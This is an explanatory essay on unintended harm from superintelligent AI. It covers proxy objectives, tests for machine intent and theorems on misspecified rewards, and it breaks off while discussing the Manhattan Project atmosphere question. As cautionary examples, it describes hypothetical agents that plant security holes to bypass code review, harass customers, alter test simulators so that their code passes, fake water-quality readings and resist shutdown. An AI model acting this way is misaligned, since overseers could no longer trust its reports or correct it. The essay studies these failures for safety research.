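# Unintended harm from superintelligent systems, and the comparison with corporations

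## What it means to cause harm without intending it

Unintended harm from a superintelligent system is damage the system does without aiming to. The physicist Stephen Hawking wrote in October 2015 that "the real risk with AI isn't malice but competence," in answers to Reddit users that Tegmark (2015) reprinted in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*. His well-known example was a hydroelectric project that floods a valley with an anthill in it. The person running the project has nothing against ants, but the ants drown. Hawking did not want humanity to end up in the ants' position.

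Hawking was replying to a teacher of AI and robotics who told students that the talk of evil machines was overblown. The teacher thought the real danger was that AI, like any complex, half-understood code, does unpredictable things in unusual cases. Hawking agreed that the media often misrepresent the worry, but he was worried about a system that succeeds at a goal that leaves people out, rather than one that fails. Neither danger requires a machine that wishes anyone ill, so *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats "Will AI hate humanity?" as the wrong question. It also cautions that a system's ability to do harm without malice does not show that the harm would spread or that people would fail to stop it, and that each of those steps needs its own evidence.

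A superintelligence is a system that far outperforms the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking that matters. Official American usage has been much broader since September 2026, when the White House directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" for all AI, as Dickey reports in *AI by any other name?*. The reading guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises three kinds that the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and does best on work that splits into parallel parts. Bostrom reserves the term for groups far more capable than any that exist. A quality superintelligence, whatever its speed, can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot. Of the three qualities, speed probably matters most directly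 for accidents, because it leaves people less time to notice that something is going wrong.

### Four ways to do the same harm

Suppose a city puts such a system in charge of its water supply and tells it to cut the cost. Lower cost is the system's *objective*, the term for whatever people build, train or tell a system to achieve. The system is an *optimiser* because it searches among options (suppliers, pumping schedules, treatment methods) for those that best meet the objective.

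The city presumably wants safe water for less money, and cost per cubic metre is only a measurable stand-in for that, a *proxy objective*. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes a hypothetical case in which a proxy fails. Developers want an AI system to write good code, and they reward it for the number of its proposed changes that go into use. The system learns to increase that number. It first takes shortcuts where reviewers are unlikely to look. Once it has more permissions, it plants a security hole that lets it put code into use without review.

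A *side effect* is any result of an action other than its purpose. Side effects can be good, bad or trivial. Economists call a side effect an externality when it affects people outside the transaction and the price doesn't reflect it.

If the system switches the city's water supply from a reservoir to a river and the tap water becomes poisonous, the poisoning could have four different explanations.

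In the *sought harm* case, the river is no cheaper than the reservoir. Its acidic water strips lead from old pipes, and when the news gets out, households switch to bottled water and the city has less to pump. The contamination produces the saving, so the system seeks it as a means. The system would seek it as an end only if its objective counted poisoned water as a gain in itself.

In a case of *accepted harm*, the river really is cheaper, and the system also forecasts the lead. The forecast doesn't change its choice, because lead in children's blood is not a cost of supplying water. Hawking's anthill is also an example of accepted harm, provided the engineer knew about the anthill.

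*Overlooked harm* starts from the same cheap river water and a system whose model covers pumps, prices and volumes. The system never considered the lead pipes, although the city's archive lists the streets that still have them and any water chemist would have asked to see that list.

*Unforeseeable harm* is harm that no experiment or publication had given anyone a reason to test for. An example would be if the city had no lead pipes, but the river carried a compound that everyone thought was harmless, and the compound reacted with a new kind of pipe lining.

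The residents are equally ill in all four stories, but the remedies differ. More knowledge would have helped where the system overlooked the pipes, though not where it had the forecast and gave it no weight. Almost the only protection against a reaction unknown to chemistry is to try the river in one district first and keep the reservoir ready. A more capable system will presumably overlook less, but if its objective gives no weight to the harms it foresees, it will accept harms that a less capable system would have overlooked.

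Criminal lawyers in the United States use a similar scale. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal statutes that the American Law Institute issued in 1962, people cause a result *purposely* when it is their conscious object, and *knowingly* when they are aware that it is practically certain. They are *reckless* if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and *negligent* if they should be aware of such a risk but are not. Accepted harm therefore includes both knowing and reckless harm. The reckless category matters for a system that makes forecasts, because it is more likely to put the chance of contamination at 20% than at practical certainty. Where a statute does not specify a state of mind, the Code requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness. The default therefore covers accepted harm as well as intended harm, but not overlooked harm.

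Writers on AI differ on whose intention determines whether a harm is unintended. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) goes by the intention of the operator, the person or firm that deploys the system. In one of its examples, an operator who wants fewer customers to cancel deploys an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks in several steps by using software). The agent discovers that messages designed to make people feel guilty reduce cancellations, and it escalates to harassment. The paper classes this harm as unintentional because the operator never sought it. Judged by what the agent was doing, however, the harm looks intentional, because the guilt is what keeps the customers. The four stories about the water supply go by the system's intention, and by that standard a harm can be intentional even if it completely surprises the people in charge.

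The difference between intended and unintended harm could matter in court. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) argues for holding manufacturers to a higher standard when their agents cause harm intentionally than when the harm is negligent or accidental. Applying any such rule would require a way to tell what a machine intends.

### What a machine can intend

A rough test for intent is whether the system would have chosen differently if the action had not produced the harm. In the story of accepted harm, the system would still have switched to the river without the lead, so the lead was not its reason, whereas in the story of sought harm it would have had no reason to switch.

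Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, turn the question round and make it exact. Guarantee the result whatever the system does, and ask whether some other action would then be just as good for it. If so, the system took the original action in order to bring the result about. For the water supply, the system intends the contamination if

expected score (switch) ≤ expected score (stay, with contamination guaranteed).

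Suppose switching to the river saves $10 million a year and staying with the reservoir normally saves nothing. If the saving comes from the river being cheaper, staying with the reservoir still saves nothing even when contamination is guaranteed. The $10 million saved by switching is not less than or equal to zero, so the system did not intend the contamination. If the saving comes from frightened households, guaranteed contamination frightens them just as much without the switch. Staying then also saves $10 million, so the condition holds.

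The full definition allows an action to have several reasons. Someone may give to charity to help people, to look generous and to get a tax deduction, and might keep the money if any one of these were missing. Ward and colleagues therefore test sets of results together and count only the smallest set that explains the choice, so receiving the charity's newsletter is not a reason for the gift. The definition also covers the steps of a plan, so a robot that resists being switched off in order to finish fetching coffee intends the resistance as well as the coffee.

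The test is designed not to count a harm as intended if the agent merely accepts it. In one of the paper's examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance, knowing that the fire will destroy Alice's car, and the test finds that he did not intend to destroy the car. This approach has a respectable philosophical tradition behind it. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) summarises Michael Bratman's theory of intention as holding that agents need not intend all the side effects they expect. Lawyers, however, have a second notion, *indirect intent*, for side effects that are almost certain, as when someone bombs a plane to collect the insurance on it and has no particular wish for the passengers to die. Alice loses her car whether or not Bob intended it, so finding that a system did not intend a harm is little reason to worry less about the harm.

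The verdict also depends on how one describes the result. In the earlier example, the system contaminates the water to frighten people off it, so it intends the contamination. But the test classes the illness of those who drank before the news broke as a side effect. If that illness were guaranteed without any contamination or scare, the city would stay with the reservoir and save nothing. Few of the people who fell ill would find this distinction persuasive.

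In practice nobody can read a system's expected scores from its internals, so Ward and colleagues add a version that needs only behaviour. They fix the result from outside and see whether the system changes what it does. They apply this to an agent that earlier researchers had trained on the video game CoinRun, where the coin always lay at the far end of the level. When those researchers put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still ran to the end, so getting the coin had not been its reason for running there. Ward and colleagues also tested OpenAI's language model GPT-4. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call emergency services and not to self-treat. Once the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. This change is evidence that the first answer was meant to get the user to seek help.

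Another of their trials gave a less clear result. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 when asked, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4." Read literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues offer two explanations, and the behaviour fits both. GPT-4 may not have connected the French text with C-4 until the user named it, in which case it overlooked the harm. Or it may have understood all along, and the extra sentence changed how it weighed being helpful against being harmless, in which case it may well have taught the user on purpose. Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural version of the definition agrees with the original only for a system that picks the best option under every change to its situation. They say it is unclear how far language models meet that condition,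 and a handful of prompts to one model cannot settle the question.

Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose scoring a system from 0 to 4 on each of five traits, rather than giving a yes-or-no verdict: purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence. The average places the system on one of five levels, and higher levels call for closer supervision. A hypothetical assistant that drafts and revises contracts with little oversight scores about 3.0. Chiappetta and Mahari acknowledge that the scale has not yet been validated. It also rates how far a system behaves like something with intentions, not whether the system intended a particular harm. The foresight score could still be informative, because a system that scores low on it is more likely to cause overlooked harm than accepted harm.

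### Google DeepMind's four risk areas

In the Google DeepMind paper, Shah and colleagues sort risks by their structure, such as which party, if any, has bad intent. The "AGI" in their title stands for artificial general intelligence, by which they mean a system that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

| Risk area | What the people involved intend | What the AI system knows | Example |
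|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | The user wants the harm; the developer does not | Not part of the definition | Helping a hacker attack critical infrastructure |
| Misalignment | The developer does not want the harm | It causes the harm "knowingly" | Giving confident answers that it knows are wrong |
| Mistakes | Neither user nor developer wants the harm | It does not know that harm will follow | Overloading a power line without knowing that the line needs maintenance |
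| Structural risks | Nobody wants the harm | No single system is at fault | Humanity gradually losing control as AI takes over political and economic responsibilities |

They describe this as "not a categorization", because the areas overlap and do not cover everything. (A taxonomy by the researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, which goes by who is accountable, does aim to be exhaustive.)

Harm that a system seeks or accepts counts as misalignment if the developer did not want it, and unforeseeable harm counts as a mistake. Overlooked harm is harder to classify because Shah and colleagues use the word "know" very broadly. They count a system's behaviour as misaligned if it does harm for *intrinsic reasons* that its designers would not endorse. These reasons are factors present in the system or in its training. The system need not be able to put them into words, as long as a probe, a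 small program that reads a model's internal activity, could identify them. *Extrinsic reasons* lie in the system's surroundings. For example, an AI system might make a joke about death that would normally be funny, because nobody has told it that the user is at a funeral.

If the city never gave the system its pipe archive, the lead contamination is a mistake. If the system had the archive and had learned from textbooks what acidic water does to lead, and a probe could show that both facts influenced its decision, the contamination is misalignment, even if the system would sincerely deny having thought of it. A training reward that counted only cost would also be an intrinsic reason. This line is defensible, since in principle developers can find such a fault by examining the system alone. But it stretches the paper's summary of misalignment, whose "key driver" is that "The AI is an adversary".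 That description fits a system that poisons the water to scare people, but it fits poorly when the system has no use for the poison and merely gives it no weight.

Shah and colleagues set mistakes aside as much less likely than misuse or misalignment to cause severe harm. They argue that ordinary safety engineering has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, and that defences that can withstand a deliberate attacker should also withstand a mistake. They think a mistake could still be severe in military use, where competition may push people to deploy systems despite the danger, and in research, where an AI system might design a new compound without knowing that it has destructive properties. They compare such a compound with ice-nine, the fictional material in Kurt Vonnegut's 1963 novel. Their optimism may not extend to superintelligence, because they leave "novel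 risks from superintelligence" to future work. A system that invents materials no human chemist could have designed would often be doing the kind of research they identify as dangerous.

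## Consequences that the objective leaves out

When a system foresees a harm and accepts it, the usual cause is that its objective leaves out something people care about. The computer scientist Stuart Russell explained the danger in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), his contribution to an online discussion of Jaron Lanier's essay *The Myth Of AI* (2014). He wrote that a system optimising a function of many variables, when its objective depends on only some of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result may be highly undesirable. Russell compared this with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then could not eat.

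The system pushes omitted variables to extremes because nothing in its objective gives it a reason to stop. If the city's objective for its water system contains only cost, every dollar cut from water treatment improves the score, until there is no treatment left to cut. Russell wrote "often" because the system changes an omitted variable only if doing so helps with something in the objective. It would leave the colour of the pump-house doors alone, since repainting them saves nothing. But money, land, energy and people's attention have so many uses that a capable system could probably improve its score at the expense of most things people value.

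### Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) turns this observation into theorems. The paper describes the world by a list of attributes, and people's true utility rises with each one. Each attribute has a minimum level, and because the attributes compete for shared resources, a constraint limits how much of them can exist at once. Nobody can write down the whole list, so people give the system a proxy utility based on only some of the attributes. The system then changes the world gradually, always within the constraint, to make the proxy as high as possible.

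Suppose three goods share 12 units of a resource, and none can receive less than 0.01 units. True utility is the sum of the natural logarithms of the three amounts, so each extra unit of a good adds less utility than the one before. The proxy includes only the first two goods.

| Amounts of the three goods | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 10 | 0 | 2.30 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 2.77 | 4.16 |
| 5.995, 5.995, 0.01 | 3.58 | -1.02 |

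The system helps people at first, because they started with far more of the third good than they needed and too little of the other two. Beyond (4, 4, 4) it does damage, although people remain better off than at the start until the third good falls to about 0.29 units. By then the proxy has reached 3.53, so all of the net harm comes during its last 0.05 of increase. Anyone who watched only the proxy would see steady progress that was levelling off.

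Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 1 shows that if a system optimising a proxy settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the system could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. The proxy would rise, so the system would not have settled. The argument does not require the optimiser to be a machine, and the proxy could be profit.

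The outcome may be tolerable, however, if the omitted good cannot fall too far. If the third good had a floor of 1 unit, the system would stop at (5.5, 5.5, 1) with a true utility of 3.41, which is worse than the best state but better than the starting one. Theorem 2 gives conditions under which optimising an incomplete proxy is certain to push true utility below any chosen level. It therefore requires the floor of an omitted attribute to be low enough. With a floor of 0.0001, the example ends at a utility of about -5.63.

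Theorem 2 also has a condition on what people value. For any level of utility, the states that are both possible and at least that good must form a *compact* set, which here means roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. The logarithms meet this condition because no amount of the first two goods that fits into 12 units can make up for the third vanishing. If true utility were the total number of units, people would be as happy with twelve units of one good as with four of each, and omitting a good would do them no harm. When the condition holds, every incomplete proxy eventually does the damage, whatever algorithm the system uses. If it fails, there is some incomplete proxy and some path along which true utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

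The condition is likely to hold when people value each extra unit of an attribute less the more of it they have. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell measure this by *sensitivity*, roughly the utility that people gain from putting one more unit of resource into an attribute. In the three-goods example, a good's sensitivity is one divided by its amount. The sensitivities start at 1, 1 and 0.1 and end at about 0.17, 0.17 and 100. At the end, people would therefore gain far more from a little more of the third good, which the system is still holding at its floor, than from the same increase in either of the others.

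Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but revenue is much easier to measure than well-being. The four attributes compete for the user's attention and for space on the page. When the system optimizes a proxy that includes only revenue and quality of engagement, true utility rises, levels off and then falls below its starting level. The same happens with every other pair of attributes. These curves come from equations the two researchers chose, not from measurements of a real site.

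Experiments with language models have produced a similar curve. Developers often train such models on a *reward model*, a program that has learned to predict which answers people prefer. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises a study by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton in which the score from the reward model kept rising while true performance peaked and then declined. The study measured "true" performance with another fixed model that stood in for human judges, so it is less direct evidence of what would happen with people.

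The cause in such cases is often a poor measurement rather than a missing attribute. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how high scores match real quality early in training, but superficial features come to dominate once training reaches answers unlike those people had judged. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits the learned reward into a true part and a spurious part. It constructs a case with two possible values in which a reward that looks predictive during training lowers the share of acceptable answers. For example, a reward that weighted acceptability and a confident tone equally would favour an answer scoring 0.6 for acceptability and 0.9 for tone over one scoring 0.8 for acceptability and 0.2 for tone.

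### Remedies within the model

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that people in their model have ways to avoid this harm, provided that true utility and the constraint are smooth and have the usual curvature of economic models. One is to forbid the system to change any attribute that the proxy omits. If the proxy matches people's preferences over the remaining attributes, every gain in the proxy is then a gain in true utility. In the three-goods example, this rule prevents harm but leaves the system nothing to improve, because the third good keeps its 10 units and the other two already share the remaining 2 equally. The rule is also hard to apply, because it covers a long list of attributes that nobody has written down. Penalties on side effects are attempts to approximate it.

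In another version of the model, people can keep revising the objective. They inspect the world at regular intervals and may replace the proxy or switch the system off. Inspection alone does not guarantee safety, because between two checks the system might destroy a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy. People who plan for the worst case should therefore switch the system off immediately.

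Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also assume that the system is efficient, meaning that it takes resources from omitted attributes only when it will use those resources. If the proxy contains the attributes to which people are currently most sensitive, true utility rises along with the proxy, at least at first. At (1, 1, 10), those attributes are the first two goods, so a proxy containing them is the right one to start with. It ends in disaster if left in place, so people need to withdraw it at (4, 4, 4), where the three sensitivities are equal.

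This guarantee fails if the system changes the world faster than people can notice and respond, or if it obstructs attempts to change its objective, like the coffee-fetching robot that resists being switched off. A superintelligence could do both.

Combining the two methods works even better. At each step, people give the system a proxy that contains only the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the system holds everything else fixed. Resources then flow from the attribute people care about least to the one they care about most, and the world converges on the best possible state. However, people can choose those two attributes only if they know how much they care about every attribute at that moment, and the original problem arose because they could not list all the attributes they care about.

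### Small errors everywhere and large errors in a few places

An objective that is nearly right for every possible state can lead to only a small loss. Suppose the proxy score of every state is within ε of its true utility, and the system picks the state with the highest proxy score. The true utility of that state is at least its proxy score minus ε. Its proxy score is at least as high as that of the state people would like best, whose proxy score is at least its true utility minus ε. The system's choice is therefore at most 2ε worse than the best available. If utility runs from 0 to 1 and the proxy is never off by more than 0.01, people lose at most 0.02, however capable the system is.

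The proxy in the three-goods example gives no such protection. Its error is the logarithm of the third amount, which is zero when people have 1 unit and grows in size without limit as the amount approaches zero. An objective can also be almost perfect in ordinary situations but very wrong in a few unusual ones. Suppose the city adds the lead level at 200 test taps to its system's objective. The readings nearly always match the lead in the water people drink. But if the system flushes the pipes behind those taps shortly before each sample, the readings are clean while residents still drink lead.

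Testing does little to reveal an error of this kind. In a test that samples ordinary situations, the proxy's readings are accurate, with an average error close to zero. But the system searches for the situations with the highest score, and these are likely to include one where the proxy's score is far too high.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two trains approaching a junction. An AI system controls two switches, so there are four possible settings. People value them at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last is a crash. The system's values match people's on the first three, but it rates the crash at 1 and therefore chooses it. With twenty switches there would be more than a million settings, and a random check would almost certainly miss a single one with the wrong value.

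Cross and colleagues prove that in a finite world where people regard no outcome as perfect, one wrong value is enough to allow a catastrophic proxy. In a continuous world, however closely designers require the proxy's values to agree with human values, some proxy will meet the requirement and still lead to the worst outcome, as long as the requirement allows any disagreement. Cross and colleagues construct such a proxy by essentially copying the human values and adding a very thin spike of high value at the point people like least, which is where a sufficiently powerful optimiser ends up.

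Cross and colleagues also discuss a criticism of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, which they attribute to Neth (2026), that a proxy might include everything people care about in a simplified form. They find that such a proxy can still strike the wrong balance. In their example, the objective of a restaurant's AI system includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. Some proxies that increase with both are highest when the system serves as many meals as possible and sacrifices satisfaction completely. The result is still efficient, in the sense that neither attribute could be improved without reducing the other.

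How wrong the weights must be to cause harm depends on the case. In the three-goods example, leaving the third good out of the proxy altogether is much more dangerous than giving it the wrong weight. If the proxy gives that good a hundredth of its proper weight, the system leaves people with 0.06 units of it and a true utility of 0.76, well below the initial 2.30. At a tenth of the proper weight, they keep 0.57 units and their utility rises to 2.93, so the system leaves them better off.

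The theorems about spikes prove that bad proxies exist, but not that training would produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their spiked function as unnatural. Machine learning seems to favour simple functions, which may make such spikes rare. Estimating their probability would require knowing what counts as simple for a particular training process, and nobody has settled that.

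One possible precaution is to limit the search. A *quantiliser*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, picks at random from, say, the top 1% of actions instead of always choosing the best. Twenty on/off switches have about a million possible settings. If the objective wrongly ranks a setting that causes a crash as the best, a perfect optimiser would choose it every time, while a quantiliser would choose it about once in 10,000 attempts.

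### How much information a safe objective needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much designers would have to tell a very capable agent to make it safe. They study *consequentialist* objectives, which score the outcome but not how the agent achieved it. The alternative is to judge actions directly, for example by training a system to imitate people. An agent that imitates people is unlikely to discover a cure that no person knows how to find. A consequentialist objective lets designers reward the cure without knowing the method, but it also rewards a cure found by a method they would have rejected.

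Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparison with two baselines. The *contemporary value* is the best that an agent can expect to achieve with a policy containing no information about the world or about people's preferences. Their example is a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network, which falls over and lies there, leaving the world about as good as it was before anyone built the robot. The *primordial value* is what people can expect if a superintelligent agent pursues an objective with no connection to their preferences. That agent very effectively rearranges the world into an arbitrary state. Marklund and colleagues assume that nearly all such states are worth close to nothing to people, so the primordial value is far below the contemporary value.

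They set a safety threshold somewhere between the two values and call any performance below it catastrophic. The definition is relative, so a catastrophe could be the ruin of one company's power grid and need not threaten civilisation. It also need not be the worst conceivable result, which would come from an agent that tried to minimise human welfare.

Marklund and colleagues' main example is a power grid. A utility puts a coding agent in charge of the software that runs its grid, with an objective based on the number of outages and on whether the code passes periodic tests in a simulator. Most outages happen because protective equipment shuts down part of the grid when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits, and outages become rarer. The new code would fail the tests, so the agent also changes the simulator. Both measures improve while the risk of a catastrophic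 blackout grows. The utility could forbid these two tricks once it knew about them, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many possible tricks for anyone to list in advance.

Their main theorem sets a minimum for the information that the proxy must carry about people's true preferences if the agent is to perform at or above the threshold:

information ≥ (1 ÷ attainability) × D(threshold, baseline).

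The *attainability* of an outcome is the chance that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, averaged over all the ways the world might turn out to be. The formula uses the most attainable outcome. The baseline is the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. D is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how far apart two probabilities are, and here it comes out in bits. With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline of 0.001,

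D = 0.5 × log₂(0.5 ÷ 0.001) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5 ÷ 0.999) ≈ 4 bits.

If the attainability is one in a million, the proxy needs about 4 million bits.

Marklund and colleagues explain the formula with a toy case in which each outcome is either safe or unsafe. In the figures used here, each outcome has a 0.001 chance of being safe, independently of the others. The outcomes fall at random into a million groups, only one of which will turn out to be attainable. The designers have to choose the proxy before they know which group that is. The agent finds out which group it is, then brings about the outcome in that group with the highest proxy score.

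The agent is therefore safe half the time only if a safe outcome ranks first in about half of the million groups. With a proxy that carried no information, a safe outcome would rank first in one group out of a thousand. Raising the chance from 0.001 to 0.5 takes about 4 bits per group. Because the outcomes are independent, information about one group doesn't help with another, so the total is about 4 million bits. The designers cannot save bits by getting some groups exactly right and neglecting the rest, because D rises at an increasing rate with the required chance of safety.

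Four million bits is half a megabyte, roughly the plain text of one novel. That hardly sounds impossible, although it is a minimum and most of what people write reveals little about their preferences. Marklund and colleagues have much larger numbers in mind for the power grid. One outcome is a complete future record of requests, data and logs, which might take terabytes to specify. The designers might need millions or billions of acceptable outcomes in case most prove unattainable.

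Those figures are illustrations, not estimates from a real system. The formula is far more sensitive to attainability than to the baseline. Making the baseline a billion times smaller raises the amount of information required less than fivefold, while the same change in attainability raises it a billionfold. The argument that the amount required is impossibly large therefore depends largely on the claim that any particular outcome is extremely hard to attain.

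### Goldilocks' Law and the danger of competence

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. The agent now starts from the best policies available without any information and is penalised for moving away from them. Some proxy and some strength of optimisation will then let the agent do better than the contemporary value, however few bits the designers can convey. The result requires only that the starting policies are not always equally good.

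The proof uses a very poor proxy, the true reward scaled down and mixed with much larger random noise. The noise has no consistent direction, so optimizing the proxy a little still improves the agent's policy slightly on average. Optimizing it hard can lead the agent to outcomes that score highly because of the noise. Similarly, optimizing the proxy in the three-goods example helps up to (4, 4, 4) and does harm after that.

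Goldilocks' Law guarantees that a useful strength of optimisation exists, but it gives no method for finding that strength, and the gain may be tiny. Developers cannot tell from the proxy when to stop, because it keeps rising. In practice, they penalise a language model for drifting too far from an earlier version of itself, or end its training early. Both measures also limit the capability they are training the model to gain, and a company whose competitors push harder may be tempted to relax them.

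If optimising a flawed objective weakly is useful but optimising it strongly is catastrophic, the danger comes from what Marklund and colleagues call "extraordinary competence rather than incompetence". Their coding agent would need considerable skill just to get a change to the grid's software accepted, so it would cause small problems at worst by acting at random.

This argument is convincing where doing damage takes skill, but less convincing at the railway junction, where setting the switches at random would crash the trains one time in four. In his 2014 essay, Lanier argued that the real problem lies in the *actuator*, the part of a machine that acts on the physical world. He imagined cheap drones that can kill people and suggested that it would make little difference whether teenagers, an AI program or a random process controlled them. An incompetent system is safe only if people have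 not already connected it to something dangerous, and a competent system might create such a connection itself even if people have not.

### How much depends on the assumptions

In their paper's abstract, Marklund and colleagues extend their results to "any objective produced by modern industrial AI development pipelines." The theorems alone don't support a claim that broad, because they rest on assumptions that current systems meet only in part.

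The theorem assumes that designers convey their preferences once, before the agent has learned about its environment, and that the objective never changes afterward. Real developers can watch what a system does and correct it, and the system can ask them when it is unsure. Marklund and colleagues recommend this kind of continual learning but leave open when it would prevent a catastrophe. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's results suggest that it could work for as long as the system is slow enough to correct and does not resist. The theorem also assumes that the designers know nothing about which outcomes will be attainable, but the engineers of a power grid know a good deal about what its software can do.

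The theorem also assumes near-perfect optimisation by an agent that knows its environment and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy score. Developers usually stop training well before that point and then deploy a model with fixed parameters. Marklund and colleagues note that such a model is not explicitly optimising a consequentialist objective when people use it. It might still behave as if it were, and they call for research on when frozen models are safe. A model that only roughly pursues high scores may never find the rare situation in which the proxy is badly wrong, but this protection weakens as models improve.

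The least realistic assumption is probably that the values of different outcomes are independent. It implies that an agent who learns that a blackout in one town is bad has learned nothing about a blackout in the next town. Marklund and colleagues recognise this problem and prove a second version of the theorem, in which outcomes fall into known categories. All outcomes in a category are equally good, so learning the value of one reveals the value of the rest. The formula stays the same, except that attainability refers to whole categories.

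They doubt that this would solve the designers' problem. They support this with a case in which the outcomes in a category are either all attainable or all unattainable, so the whole category is as hard to reach as any single member. That assumption may be reasonable for a narrow category, but it is hard to accept for a broad one such as "the grid works, nobody gets hurt and nothing else that people value suffers", which includes an enormous number of different logs and data records. A capable agent could probably reach one of them in most circumstances. If the agent could reach some category half the time, the minimum would fall from 4 million bits to 8.

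Much therefore depends on whether AI systems can recognise what a condition such as "nothing else that people value suffers" covers, including the lead in the pipes and whatever else the designers forgot to list. If models generalise human values well, they may already have learned most of this from human writing, and a short description could be enough to point them to the right category. The argument from missing attributes would then be weaker, because the objective a model has learned can include an attribute that the designers never mentioned. The three-goods example suggests that even a rough idea of that attribute's importance would prevent much of the harm.

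However, a system can understand human values without having them as its objective. It may understand that the residents want lead-free water and still flush the test taps, if its training rewarded clean readings. Developers would have to get the system to act on its best understanding of what people want, but training on people's approval rewards whatever looks good to them.

A model that generalises well in familiar situations may still fail when a system searches hard for whatever the model scores highest. An image generator makes convincing faces by producing ones like those in its training data, even though a small change to a face can make it look wrong. Searching instead for the image that a face detector scores highest has often produced a pattern that nobody would take for a face. A system that has to achieve what no human has achieved cannot simply reproduce familiar examples. The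 further it searches beyond them, the more accurate its model of human values has to be in situations that no person has judged.

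## Consequences that the system does not foresee

Even a complete objective would protect people only from the harms that a system foresees. The city's water system could value children's health as much as any parent would and still poison them if it had never considered the pipes. A *blind spot* is a consequence that a system does not predict, or one that it predicts but does not recognise as a harm.

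A superintelligence would presumably have fewer blind spots than people about anything people already do. But its owners would also want to use it for things nobody has done before.

### The incompetence gap

*Superintelligent AI will make mistakes*, a January 2025 post by the pseudonymous blogger juggins, argues that a system of any intelligence will get things wrong. The post distinguishes knowing facts from knowing how to do things. Know-how is what makes a system useful or dangerous, and a system gains it by acting and finding out what happens. That involves failure, because a learner who succeeds every time has nothing left to learn about the task. However skilled the system becomes, there are always harder tasks, and its existing skills only partly carry over to them. A system that keeps taking on harder tasks will therefore keep failing at some of them.

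The *incompetence gap* is the post's term for the distance between what a system attempts and what it can do reliably. The same gap does more damage in a more powerful system. An engineering firm that overreaches can bring down a bridge, where a child would only break a cup. In a reply to a reader, the author wrote that a superintelligence could overpower people on purpose but also "may accidentally screw up some super-advanced physics". Marklund and colleagues attribute catastrophe to a system's competence, whereas in an accident of this kind the system fails at what it set out to do.

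Learning almost certainly involves failure, but the failures can be harmless. A chess program, for example, can lose millions of games to itself overnight. The argument implies a catastrophe only if the system has to learn in the real world, on a task where a single failure could do terrible damage.

The existence of a harder task does not mean that anyone will attempt it. A system that tried only what it could do reliably would have no incompetence gap, however limited its abilities. The gap opens when a system misjudges its own ability, or when its owners push it to attempt tasks it cannot do reliably. The post predicts that companies will release AI systems that are very impressive and also "screw a lot of things up". A system that understood how badly it could fail might become reluctant to do some of what people asked.

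Even a small failure rate matters if the system makes enough attempts. A system that is 99.9% reliable has a 63% chance of failing at least once in a thousand independent attempts.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

Some physicists have already had to judge, before acting, whether a new technology might destroy the world. In 1942 a small group met in Berkeley to discuss how to build an atomic bomb, and Edward Teller asked what the bomb would do to the air. Most of the air is nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei release energy if they fuse. If the bomb made enough of them fuse, the heat might set off the nitrogen around them, and the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere.

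The physicist Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, told this story in a 1991 interview, which Horgan reprinted in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. J. Robert Oppenheimer was alarmed enough to take the question to his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile, Bethe calculated how easily two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to fuse, and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely".

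Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin gave the full argument in a 1946 report, which Wiescher and Langanke (2024) explain in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*. A heated region of air gains energy from fusion and loses it as its electrons emit X-rays, which escape because the air is transparent to them. The burning can spread only if the gain is larger than the loss. The three physicists called the ratio of loss to gain the "safety factor" and found that it stayed above 1 at every temperature.

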